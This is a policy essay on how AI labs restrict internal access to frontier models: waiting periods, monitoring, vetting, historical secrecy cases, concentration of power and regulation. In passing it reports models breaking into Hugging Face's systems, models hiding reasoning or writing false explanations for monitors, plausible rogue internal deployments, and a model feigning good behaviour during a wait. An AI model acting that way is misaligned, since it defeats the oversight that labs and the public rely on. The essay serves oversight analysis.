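Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. This does not limit anyone's access, because the model does not exist yet. The six weeks apply to pretraining, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), although Johnson describes them as a delay to a model's release. The company paused general releases separately. The table lists the company's measures.

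| Measure | What Anthropic holds back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Review before internal use | Use of a new model by most staff | 24 hours for Mythos Preview |
| Delayed internal deployment | Full internal use of one unnamed model | While the company tested it and improved its controls |
| Waiting period | Use of a new frontier model for capabilities research | 14 days after training |
| Release pause | General release of new frontier models | Until filters against misuse improve |
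| Pretraining delay | The start of training for the next model | At least six weeks, to January |

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" for companies that are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project estimates that the pretraining delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Much of the progress continues during the delay because other research does.

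That estimate does not measure the delay's main purpose, which was to give Anthropic time to protect the next model's weights and improve its alignment. The Straits Times reports that the delay helped the company move staff into security and monitoring and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. No incident prompted the delay, and Anthropic will extend it if progress by January is not good enough.

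### Finding hidden faults in two weeks

Two weeks may be too short to find a fault that appears rarely or only in long tasks. The Straits Times points out that Anthropic chose a much shorter wait than Amodei himself recommends, and attributes this to pressure from competitors and investors. Amodei replies that even a short wait stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next one. Lifland wants a longer period but sees value in practising the technique.

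Anthropic's wait has an advantage over locking a model away, because staff can use the model for other work and monitors can watch what it does. A lab whose staff and agents generate 200,000 answers a day would collect 2.8 million in 14 days, probably including several examples of a behaviour that occurs once in 500,000 answers. The monitors would still have to recognise those examples, and a model that was hiding its goals might behave well for the whole wait.

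The bigger weakness is that the wait can end before the lab has dealt with the problems found during it. If monitors find a serious fault on day 13, the lab has one day to fix it. Anthropic could avoid this by treating 14 days as a minimum and requiring a satisfactory review before capabilities research begins.

### Separating safety research from capabilities research

The ban also depends on distinguishing safety work from capabilities work, and the line between them is often unclear. Suppose a safety researcher uses the new model to speed up the software that runs alignment experiments. If the pretraining team uses the same software, the speedup also helps them build the next model. Training a model not to cheat on its exercises is alignment work, but it can also make the model better at real tasks.

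Sorting people by team would not solve this, particularly at Anthropic. The company recently moved dozens of technical staff from its main capabilities teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and is now moving more than 100 others, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). These people can do useful safety work with a new model during the wait, but they also know how to use it to improve the next one.

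A lab could instead decide which work to allow by where the results go. During the wait, the new model could write tests and analyse its own failures, but none of its code, data or experimental designs could be used in training the next model. Software can partly enforce this by keeping the new model's agents out of the training code and data stores, but someone could still read the model's suggestions and type them in by hand, so the lab would also need logs of what people asked. The rule would block some good alignment work, which researchers could do after the wait or with an older model.

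### Rivals without a waiting period

Anthropic's wait does not bind other companies. If a competitor uses each new model for research immediately, it may overtake Anthropic, and the most capable models would then come from a less cautious company. Amodei's main answer is legislation that would hold all US companies to the same rule.

Until then, Amodei relies on setting an example. New recruits at Anthropic often say that a particular responsible practice attracted them, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's safety standards are still badly inadequate and that its race to build superintelligence also encourages others to race. Lifland argues that a long enough slowdown probably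 requires an agreement with China, which a US law alone would not provide.

The 14-day wait itself probably does little to weaken Anthropic's competitive position, since the companies are usually a few months apart. A wait of 60 to 90 days could erase most of a company's lead, so a company is unlikely to adopt one unless its competitors do too.

OpenAI has instead limited use by type of work. After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for work that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then considered each type of work separately. Some resumed under new controls, while the rest had to wait for further changes. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that safety and alignment work would move to the more secure systems first, similar to the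 order in a staged opening.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this later stage of training, a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in August. Like Anthropic's pretraining delay, these pauses held back training rather than the use of a finished model.

OpenAI required monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

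Google DeepMind's safety framework also makes internal safeguards depend on risk. Constantin reports that the day before Anthropic announced its wait, Google DeepMind credited a leap in its Gemini models to AI helping to improve its own successors. A 14-day wait would restrict that use.

Conditions like OpenAI's make access depend on what a lab has fixed, while a waiting period ends on a set date regardless. But the company that wants to use the model usually decides whether it has met the conditions, and it can decide quickly. Outsiders can more easily check whether a company has observed a waiting period, provided they can find out when training ended and what staff did with the model afterwards.

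## What restriction costs research

Limiting who can use a lab's best model makes a breach less likely, but it also slows the work people could have done with the model. A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how a lab could weigh the lower risk against the slower work.

### A simple calculation

Suppose each person with access has a 0.1% chance per year of causing a serious breach, such as the theft of the weights, and that these chances are independent. If n people have access, the chance of at least one breach in a year is

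1 − 0.999ⁿ

This risk is about 2% for 20 people, 10% for 100 and 63% for 1,000. A lab with 1,000 people on the list can reduce its risk to 39% either by halving each person's risk through better vetting and monitoring or by taking access away from 500 people. Only the second option stops people from using the model.

How much research a lab loses by shortening its access list depends on how quickly the value of access falls as the lab adds people, starting with those who need it most. The table compares two cases. In the first, the tenth person's access is worth a tenth as much as the first person's, and the hundredth person's a hundredth as much. In the second, everyone's access is worth the same.

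| People with access | Chance of a breach in a year | Research value kept, steep fall | Research value kept, no fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 48% | 2% |
| 100 | 10% | 69% | 10% |
| 500 | 39% | 91% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 100% | 100% |

A lab that cuts its access list from 1,000 people to 100 keeps more than two-thirds of the benefit if the value of access falls steeply from one person to the next, but only 10% if the value is the same for everyone.

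To decide how many people should have access, the lab also needs to estimate how much a breach would cost. If the cost is $10 billion, the first person on the list adds $10 million a year in expected losses, so their access is worthwhile only if it increases the value of their work by more than that. Much of the cost may fall on the public, and a company that counts only its own losses will give access to too many people. Gekker and colleagues make a similar point about security spending and want public money for measures that no single company can justify commercially.

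The least safe assumption is probably that each person's risk is independent. A flaw in the storage software can expose the weights no matter how few people have access. If there is a 5% yearly chance of such a flaw leading to a theft, cutting the list from 1,000 people to 20 reduces the total risk from 65% to 7%, rather than to the 2% expected without the flaw.

Each person's risk of causing a breach may also rise as the access list gets shorter, because a foreign agency will focus on whoever still has access. If a cut from 1,000 people to 100 makes each remaining person five times as likely to cause a breach, the total risk is 39%, instead of the 10% it would be if each person's risk stayed the same.

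The formula also leaves out any breach after the first, so the 1,001st person adds only 0.04 percentage points of risk, compared with 0.1 for the first person. A second thief could be much more dangerous than the first, so this smaller increase does not by itself mean that a lab with a long list might as well let everyone in.

The 0.1% figure is a guess, and no lab appears to have published data that would support a better one. The value columns are just as uncertain. They are calculated as if each person's research were separate, although researchers often depend on what their colleagues know.

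### Compartments in the Manhattan Project

The best-known dispute over how restriction affects research took place during the development of the atomic bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted each person to know "everything he needed to know to do his job and nothing else". Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, thought its scientists could not develop the bomb without talking across divisions. Groves reluctantly let them talk freely inside the laboratory, which was on a remote, guarded site with censored mail. Oppenheimer held a weekly meeting for the scientific staff on the state of the whole project.

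Security restrictions drove away at least one senior scientist on the Manhattan Project. The physicist Edward Condon resigned as Oppenheimer's deputy after about six weeks, following a row over Oppenheimer discussing the work with the head of the project's Chicago laboratory. Condon called the concern with security "morbidly depressing".

Some errors also went unnoticed because the people who could have recognised them were in another compartment. The physicist Richard Feynman later described how a colleague from Los Alamos visited the uranium plant at Oak Ridge and found workers storing uranium solution in a way that could have started a chain reaction. The workers could not see the danger because nobody had told them that a chain reaction takes much less uranium when the uranium is dissolved in water. Los Alamos had to explain some of the physics to make the plant safe.

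Feynman also thought that secrecy made people work more slowly. A group of young soldiers ran calculations on punched-card machines without knowing what they were for, and finished three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission to tell them, they finished nine in three months, a rate nine times as high. Practice and better methods probably explain part of the improvement, and the story relies on the memory of Feynman, who disliked the rules.

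Compartments can also lead to duplicated or neglected work. A Navy laboratory developed a way to enrich uranium, largely cut off from the army's project. In April 1944, Oppenheimer told Groves that the method could supply partly enriched material to the army's plants, and the army quickly built a plant to use it. Groves had known about the Navy's work since 1942 but thought little of it, so secrecy was only part of the reason for the delay.

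People also get around rules that slow them down. Feynman recalled opening colleagues' locked filing cabinets to borrow reports when the owners were away. At an AI lab, someone without access could ask a colleague to run a few prompts. The log would then list the colleague as the user, which is worse for security than if the lab had approved the access.

Openness also did serious harm. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. However, even a strict need-to-know rule would have let him see much of what he passed on, because he worked on the theory of that bomb.

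An AI lab can't copy Los Alamos completely, because its staff live in ordinary cities and can leave for a competitor, and a thief can copy a model far more easily than a bomb factory. The lesson that carries over best is that compartments can hide errors. If only one team can see how a lab grades its models during training, for example, nobody else can notice that the grading rewards cheating. OpenAI's staff reportedly found that information tenting made it harder for teams to work together. No lab appears to have measured how much work its compartments duplicate or how often staff get around them.

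The effect on recruitment is similarly hard to measure. Researchers want to use the best tools, and foreign researchers have seen how quickly they can lose access, as those at Anthropic did in June 2026. But Amodei says some people prefer a careful employer, so stricter rules may attract some recruits and put off others.

### Secret patents in the Second World War

A wartime patent programme provides better figures on the harm from secrecy, although it restricted outsiders more than colleagues. From 1940, the US patent office could order inventors to keep an invention secret and could delay their patent for as long as national security required. It issued about 11,200 such orders, covering roughly one in 25 patent applications, and cancelled most of them together in November 1945. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) used this sudden end to study the effects of the orders.

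Officials chose the more important inventions for secrecy, so a direct comparison of secret and ordinary patents would have been misleading. Secret patents eventually received over 1.5 times as many citations from later patents as typical ones of the same type and year. Gross therefore also compared inventions that had been secret for different lengths of time. An invention from 1940 could have been secret for five years, but one from early 1945 for only a few months. He measured each group against other patents of the same type and year, and left out Manhattan Project patents because most stayed secret after the war.

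Among secret patents from companies without wartime research contracts, those filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive later citations than those filed in 1940. The gap was widest for citations from inventions three or four years later, and then it faded. Gross concludes that secrecy prevented a generation of follow-on inventions, but that inventors did not permanently forget the original ideas.

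Companies also changed what they worked on. Those that received many secrecy orders were more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, and this lasted until at least 1960. Small companies and those without government contracts reacted most strongly. Secrecy also hurt sales. Gross searched the catalogues of Du Pont, a large chemical company, for 572 chemical terms that were new in wartime patents. About 10% of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions, compared with almost none of the terms from secret patents, but this difference had disappeared by 1949.

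The orders did keep the inventions secret, however. Words that first appeared in the titles of secret patents suddenly became more common in books and other patents from 1945, when the orders ended. Before then, writers had used them no more often than other new technical words.

These results have some limits. Gross could not count citations from before 1947, when the patent office began printing them. Companies may also have kept inventing but stopped applying for patents. Gross doubts this because large companies reacted less, even though they find it easier to keep trade secrets.

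Companies with wartime research contracts could ask for permission to share a secret invention with reliable partners, and Gross found no detectable loss of later citations to their patents. This may be the most useful result for an AI lab, because it suggests that secrecy harms research less when people who need the information have a way to get it. But these companies also had a government customer, which could explain the difference.

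The wartime orders kept inventions from almost everyone, whereas an access tier lets some colleagues build on a model. Restrictions on a model may also end within months, when a better one replaces it. Restriction therefore probably hinders each person less in a lab, but even a few months' delay matters more in a field that moves this quickly. Researchers who expect repeated refusals might also switch to less sensitive topics, as the companies did.

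### Waiting for clearance

Government clearance times show how long thorough vetting can take. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, reports official 2026 figures for defence contractors' employees. The Performance Accountability Council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Review (FY26-Q2)* (2026) gives shorter times, but it covers the whole government and leaves out the slowest tenth of cases. The council's next report, *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), gives the time for the investigation alone.

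| What the figure measures | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Whole process for contractors, average of all cases | 197 days | 243 days |
| Whole process across government, fastest 90% | 92 days | 205 days |
| Investigation only, fastest 90% | 40 days | 60 days |

Background investigations have become much quicker since 2024, when the higher-risk ones took 157 days. But GAO, Congress's auditor, found that the average time for a first Top Secret clearance rose between 2022 and 2025.

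The investigation takes less than half of the contractors' 243 days. Officials then take 126 days on average to reach a decision. A lab that does its own vetting could avoid much of this wait by employing enough people to make the decisions.

People with clearance may still have to wait, because some secret programmes also require separate approval for each compartment. At a March 2026 public meeting of NISPPAC (2026), a committee that advises the government on contractors' security, a representative of defence companies complained that the problems with this approval had gone unsolved for more than a year.

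A clearance takes 243 days, about five times as long as the 47 days between METR's first observations of Claude Mythos 5.2 and the model's release. Because a clearance covers a person rather than a particular model, a lab can vet staff before a new model arrives. If it waited until then, the model would be on sale long before those staff could use it internally. With advance vetting, the wait mainly affects new employees and those who move to more sensitive jobs.

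Waiting for security clearances could affect many people at a fast-growing lab. A lab that hires 600 researchers a year and makes each wait 243 days would have about 400 people waiting at any time. They could work with released models in the meantime, so the lab would lose only part of their output.

The government reduces the time lost to waiting by letting people start work before the final decision. The Performance Accountability Council estimates that about 80% of workers can start early, after initial checks such as fingerprints, though only about half of the agencies supplied data. A lab could similarly let new researchers query an unreleased model while their vetting continues. It should not let them copy the weights, because it could not undo the damage if the vetting later found a problem.

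### What the best internal model is worth

How much research a lab loses by refusing access depends on how much the model would have helped. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside attempt to measure how much AI speeds up a lab's research. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's main estimate is that AI capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the acceleration is probably due to AI.

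Suppose the rate of research progress has doubled, and AI accounts for 60% of the increase. Without AI, the rate would be 1.4 times the old one instead of twice, so losing AI altogether would slow research by 30%. An employee who can't use the newest model loses much less, because they still have the previous one.

Outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

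Employees' estimates of how much AI helps them are weak evidence. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report drew on a survey of how staff used its models. In a review that May, METR (2026) found that the survey showed little about the overall risk from AI research, partly because the sample was small and people find it hard to judge the benefit. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they took 19% longer with the tools. Today's tools are far better, but people may still misjudge how much they help.

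AI can greatly speed up individual tasks. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that Google's engineers and AI agents finished one complex code migration six times faster than would have been possible a year earlier. But Kwa, a METR researcher whose conclusions some colleagues dispute, explains why faster coding may not speed up research as much. If AI doesn't help with choosing ideas or interpreting results, those steps limit the whole project. A researcher who spends half of each week coding and codes eight times faster will finish projects only about 1.8 times as fast, and even instant coding would only double their speed.

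AI is still much weaker at coming up with research ideas. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked recent frontier models to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent human paper that the models had not seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, even with thousands of dollars of computing time. The test covered only one technique, and the labs' unreleased models may do better.

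#### Google's two accounts

Google DeepMind reported a much smaller effect than METR did. Its October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that AI was automating some parts of the work, with people still involved.

The lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression in an interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

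Both statements could be true. AI could do much of the coding and debugging while other steps keep the overall pace about the same, as Kwa's argument suggests. The situation may also have changed in a few weeks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that even public models are quickly getting better at skills used in AI research, and that these skills are becoming harder to measure. But a safety report also gives a company a reason to play down self-improvement, because a large effect would call for stronger safeguards, while an interview about new products gives the company a reason to play it up.

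The best internal models seem to speed up some research considerably, at least at Anthropic. The evidence doesn't show how much one employee loses by using the previous model. A lab could measure this by giving a new model to a randomly chosen half of the eligible staff for a few weeks and comparing how much useful work each group finishes.

#### Which access to restrict

Querying a new model helps largely with coding, which most technical staff do, so the value of access probably falls slowly from one person to the next, closer to the last column of the first table. The risk is also lower, because querying a model does not expose its weights. If each user had a 0.001% chance per year of causing a serious breach, the total risk from 1,000 users would be about 1% a year. Unless the model is unusually dangerous to use, a lab that refuses ordinary access to most of its engineers would lose a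 lot of work for little extra security.

RAND notes that most uses of a model don't require people to read the full weights freely, so a lab can withdraw that access from most of the people who have it with little harm to research.

Access is hardest to decide for the model's architecture, which is the design of the network that holds the weights, and for the lab's training methods. Many more people need to know these, including the researchers who improve a model and the engineers who make it run efficiently. Limiting access to a few people would therefore disrupt much of the research, but the information would be hard to protect if many people had it, since, as RAND points out, an engineer can memorize the architecture and leave with it.

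Slower research is not always bad for the public. Anthropic deliberately delays work on more capable models with its 14-day wait. A lab that counts every lost day as a harm assumes that faster progress is good, and that assumption is much harder to defend for capabilities research than for safety research.

### The cost to safety research

Safety researchers often need the versions of a model that a lab most wants to restrict. Evaluators may need a helpful-only version. Alignment researchers may have to fine-tune the model to find out whether training has removed a bad habit or only hidden it. Interpretability researchers need to examine the model's internal calculations, which usually requires access to the weights.

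A rule that delays a product engineer by a few hours could stop some safety work. Under the SL5 draft standard, interpretability and fine-tuning must take place inside the weight enclaves, where only tested and signed code can run. Suppose a researcher normally does ten small experiments a day, each based on the result of the last. If the lab takes half a day to approve each new piece of code, the researcher can do only two a day.

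Researchers can do some of this work on older or smaller models, which are less dangerous to share. But a new model may behave differently, and it may be the only one with the ability that worries the lab. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) covers the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and draws on private information about how the companies used them. METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people's knowledge. METR could not have shown this about the internal models by testing only released ones.

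Much less is known about the labs' own safety researchers. No leading lab appears to have published how many of them can use its best model without refusals, or how long they wait for permission.

Tight limits can also hide problems that nobody was looking for, as Anthropic found with Claude Mythos Preview.

Safety researchers should not be exempt from the rules, though. A spy on the safety team could do as much harm with a helpful-only model as a spy on any other team, and an exemption would encourage other teams to relabel their work as safety research. A lab can instead reduce the delay by vetting safety researchers before a new model arrives, approving common types of experiment in advance, and employing enough reviewers to answer the remaining requests within a day.

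When secure computers or reviewers are scarce, who goes first should depend on who is harmed by delay. Delays to product work mainly hurt the company, which therefore has a strong reason to avoid them. Much of the harm from late safety research falls on the public, so a company that follows its commercial interest will tend to put that research last. OpenAI's decision to move safety and alignment work to its more secure systems first is a useful exception.

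### Whether strong security can be fast

The SL5 Task Force thinks a lab can have very strong security without giving up fast research. Thiergart and colleagues write that their goal is "to achieve both strong security and operational effectiveness", and they see clear opportunities to adapt strict measures to how AI companies work. They want labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to.

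They are optimistic mainly because they have in mind a lab close to fully automating AI research. They expect such a lab's models to earn more from internal research than from customers, so cutting off the network that holds the models from the internet would cost the company less. AI agents could do most of the experiments inside that network, without the inconvenience that a sealed building causes human researchers.

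The design also resembles the bargain at Los Alamos. A strong outer barrier surrounds a large research network, and the strictest rules apply only to the small enclaves that hold the weights. This would preserve some of the open discussion that Oppenheimer wanted.

However, the draft contains no measurements of how fast people work under its rules, and some of the rules could greatly hinder research. If a lab can't safely connect distant data centres, staff would have to carry large files between them on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that a lab could still do some distributed training by combining the data centres' results once a day. That is 8,640 times less often than in a run that combines them every ten seconds, and nobody has shown that a frontier model would learn as well that way.

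To test how much restricting connections between buildings would harm a model, a lab could train a smaller one twice with the same computing power. One run would use normal connections, and the other would exchange results between buildings only once a day. If the second model is much worse, or needs far more computing power to catch up, the lab would have to train each protected model in a single building or accept weaker security.

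The effect on researchers needs a separate trial. For three months, a lab could randomly assign similar projects, all using an older model, to normal conditions or to a full copy of the SL5 set-up. It would record how many experiments each team finished and how long each experiment took, from first idea to usable result. The trial should include interpretability projects, since the rules on signed code affect them most.

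The same trial has to test security, because a team can work quickly by ignoring the rules. Testers posing as dishonest employees would try to steal a decoy weight file from both set-ups, and auditors would look for exceptions and shared accounts. The lab should decide beforehand how much delay it will accept, say 10%, so that it can't redefine success afterwards. If the protected teams stay within that limit and the testers can't take the file, the task force's claim becomes much more credible. If the teams keep up only because managers grant exceptions that the testers can exploit, the lab has not shown that its research is secure.

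## Power at the top tier and checks from outside

If only 20 people at a lab can use its strongest model, fewer people could steal or misuse it. But those 20, who are likely to be senior, then have a capability that nobody else has, including their colleagues. If one of them starts using the model to gain power, hardly anyone would be able to notice.

### How a short list concentrates power

Stix and colleagues describe how a small group could build up economic or political power undetected and eventually disrupt democratic institutions. In their scenario, a company uses its best model to automate AI research, its scarcest and most valuable work. That produces a better model, which speeds up the research again, so the leading company tends to pull further ahead. Its best model may then be worth more in-house than on sale, which gives the company a reason to release less. Outsiders lose the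 use of the strongest models and can no longer find out for themselves what those models can do.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI could reduce the number of people needed to seize power. Even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate, but AI systems could do those jobs instead. Davidson and colleagues worry about AI workforces loyal to one leader, models with secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and a few people having exclusive access to abilities such as hacking, weapons design and strategic planning.

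The same reasoning applies inside a company. An executive who wanted to break into a rival's systems in 2020 would have needed several skilled engineers, any of whom could have refused or told someone. With a helpful-only model that is good at hacking, the executive might be able to do it alone.

Both accounts date from 2025 and are mostly scenarios. No lab's leaders are publicly known to have used an internal model to take power. The early steps have partly happened, since labs now use their best models to build the next ones and Anthropic has kept at least one strong model off the market. The later steps, in which a lead in research turns into political power, remain guesswork.

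The loss of witnesses is easier to estimate. Suppose each person who works with a model has a 2% chance per year of noticing and reporting a particular abuse by a leader, independently of the others. With n such people, the chance that at least one reports it is

1 − 0.98ⁿ

If each person independently has a 2% chance of speaking up, the chance that at least one does is 87% for 100 people, 33% for 20 and 10% for 5. The 2% is invented, and colleagues are unlikely to act independently, because if one is afraid to speak, the others probably are too.

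### The case against opening access

As one remedy, Davidson and colleagues want developers to give several independent groups access to powerful abilities, so that no small group has them to itself.

Wide access is also dangerous, because each extra user is another person whom a foreign agency can bribe, and a model that can find flaws in nearly any software could help any user attack somebody. Sharing works best for abilities that help defenders more than attackers. It works badly for abilities that help people make biological weapons, because one malicious user could do enormous harm however many honest users there are.

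The people who can notice when someone misuses a model are those who read the logs, approve the permissions or maintain the safeguards. Ordinary users don't normally see each other's conversations with the model, so adding 100 of them might reveal very little about what the chief executive asks. A lab can therefore keep the list of users short while letting more people check on those users, which weakens security much less than opening the model to everyone.

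### Rules for the people at the top

The simplest rule is to hold executives to the same usage policy as everyone else. A chief executive has good reasons to see test results and try a product before launch, but few to query a helpful-only model alone, and should have to apply for that access like any tester. Anthropic recommends holding executives to the usage policy but has not committed to doing so itself.

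No single person should be able to remove a model's safeguards. The two-person rule doesn't guarantee this if the chief executive can dismiss both approvers, so at least one of them needs to answer to someone else, such as a committee of the board. An executive might also order the company to delete the logs or stop collecting them, even if no engineer can edit them, so a copy should go to someone management can't instruct.

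Safeguards in the model can also help. Davidson and colleagues want developers to train models to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, whoever asks, and to have experts check models for secret loyalties. A helpful-only version would not refuse, which is another reason not to give executives access to one.

Staff who report a problem also need protection, and the smaller the group, the harder this is. If five people know what a model did for the chief executive and one of them tells a regulator, promising anonymity doesn't help much, because the chief executive has only four or five people to suspect. Automatic alerts are safer for everyone in the group. For example, the system could notify the board's committee whenever anyone turns off logging, so that nobody has to decide to report the chief executive.

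All of these rules can fail if the board sides with the chief executive or is controlled by them. Stix and colleagues concede that the oversight board they propose has this weakness. They also suggest that companies tell government agencies about their internal systems in exchange for access to energy and better security. A company might accept this more readily than a plain duty to report, but it would also give the government a stake in the lab's success, and officials might then be slower to object to what they saw.

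### What staff saw in November 2026

*AI employees sound alarm* shows how much employees can learn when many of them work near a model. Mills's sources described unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI that were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and models that hid their reasoning or wrote false explanations to satisfy human monitors. Several employees thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and some feared executives would put profit before safety.

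These people could compare what they saw at work with what their leaders said and did. If only a dozen executives and trusted researchers had known about the models, the article would probably not exist.

Mills's reporting is weaker evidence about abuse of power. The sources complained about dangerous models and commercial pressure, and Mills mentions no executive who misused a model. Worried people are also more likely than others to talk to a reporter. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back even if that hurt the company.

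The article also illustrates the risk of letting many people know about a model, since someone who can tell a reporter can also tell a competitor. The obvious response for a lab embarrassed by such a story is to tell fewer people next time.

If labs stopped releasing frontier models, as some people propose, outsiders would get only the products built on them. That could prevent a great deal of misuse by customers, but it would also create the situation that Stix and colleagues fear, unless outsiders had some other way to check what the labs did.

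### What three sets of rules require

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice all apply to internal use to some extent. The table mostly follows Kwon and Casper's comparison, which describes the rules as of January 2026.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover internal use? | Yes, explicitly | Yes, explicitly, but only in New York | Probably, when a company puts a system into service for its own use |
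| Regular reports | Confidential summary of risks every quarter | Confidential summary of risks every quarter | Detailed report when a model goes on the market; before that, mainly a general safety framework |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Report at any stage of a model's life |
| Staff who report risks | Protection for some employees | No protection in the act | Companies promise not to retaliate |
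| Who has access | No duty to disclose | No duty to disclose | Company keeps a list for the weights but need not publish it |

None of the three appears to require a company to tell the public who may use its internal models, or even how many people may. A quarterly summary might include this information, but a company could describe the risk from internal use without giving any numbers on access.

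California's definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out most of what Stix and colleagues fear. It covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. An executive's quiet use of a model to gain influence over a government would not normally meet this definition.

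The law is more useful on reporting. Large developers must give certain employees an anonymous way to raise concerns, and the company's officers and directors must receive the reports every quarter. If a report accuses one of them of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to share it with that person. But the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. An engineer with a different job who came across the chief executive's logs might not be covered.

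### Three gaps in the rules

Kwon and Casper find three kinds of gap, one of which is uncertainty about what the rules cover. SB 53 and the RAISE Act attach some duties to models that a company uses "extensively" inside, but neither defines the word. A model that 15 executives use every day might not count, although the risk of concentrated power is greatest when few people have access. The EU's AI Act exempts systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. A lab could argue that this exemption covers a model used only to design other models, although Kwon and Casper consider the exemption narrow.

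Timing is another gap, because the rules require reports at fixed intervals or after important changes, while a lab can retrain an internal model or connect it to new tools on any day. Neither state specifies which changes require a new disclosure between reports, and under the EU's rules the company decides whether a change is material. Even with quarterly reports, a model's entire period of internal use can fall between two reporting dates. For example, 47 days passed between METR's first observations of Claude Mythos 5.2 and the model's release. If reporting dates fall every 91 days, independent of the company's plans, the chance that one fell within those 47 days is only about one in two.

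The last gap is that regulators know only what companies tell them. They can learn about a released product from customers who complain and researchers who test it, but they have no such sources for an internal model. An official has to know that the model exists before asking a useful question about it. Kwon and Casper call this a circular problem, because officials need information to oversee a company and oversight powers to get that information. New York requires developers to register, so officials know which companies to ask. California has no register, and neither state provides for independent checks of what companies report.

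A federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials demand a model's code, data and weights. But as Kwon and Casper read the bill, the government could enforce it only once a company released a system externally, so a company that never released its best model could ignore it.

Kwon and Casper compare this with the nuclear power and drug industries. Government inspectors work at each nuclear plant and can see monitoring data as it comes in, and a drug company must submit its trial plans before it tests a drug on people. In both industries, the government learns about the danger before the public is exposed to it.

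### What companies could disclose

The two most specific proposals would both have companies count the people with access. Delaney and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, would have companies report the figures to regulators in confidence. Charnock and colleagues, in a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, also want companies to disclose how senior those people are.

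Both kinds of information matter, because a total alone can mislead. Suppose a lab reports that 40 people may use its strongest model. The list looks like careful security if they are testers from several teams, but more like a private advantage if 30 of them are executives and their assistants. A change over time may be the best indicator. A rise from 40 users to 900 suggests a growing risk of theft or misuse, while after a fall from 900 to 12, a regulator should ask who the 12 are.

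Labs have good reason to withhold the names of people with top-tier access and the details of controls, since publishing them could help an attacker. That risk hardly justifies withholding a rough total, because a foreign agency would learn little from "fewer than 50" that it could not guess. The public also can't judge whether a regulator is acting on reports that nobody else may read, so it seems best to publish broad ranges and give the exact figures to the regulator.

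Counts of who has access also have to be accurate. A company could leave out contractors, administrators who can grant themselves access, or agents that pass on other people's requests, so someone independent has to compare the reported count with the permissions in the computer system.

### Internal audit

A company can have its own auditors make that comparison. An internal audit team checks whether a company's controls work and reports to the board instead of the managers it checks. Banks have had such teams for decades. Schuett (2024), in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function*, argues that AI developers need one to find weak risk controls, give the board accurate information and serve as a contact for whistleblowers. The EU Code of Practice also calls for signatories to make someone responsible for this kind of assurance, such as the head of internal audit.

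An auditor checking a lab's access tiers would start with the permissions set in the system, because the official list might be out of date. For each permission, the auditor would look for the application, the reason, the approvals and the end date, then check the logs to see whether its holder had used the model for the stated purpose.

A small sample is enough to find common faults. If one permission in ten has no valid reason, a random sample of 50 has a 99.5% chance of including at least one of the bad ones. But sampling is a poor way to find a single abuse by a powerful person. If one permission out of 500 is improper, a sample of 50 has a 10% chance of including it. The auditor should therefore check every permission in the top tier, starting with those of senior executives.

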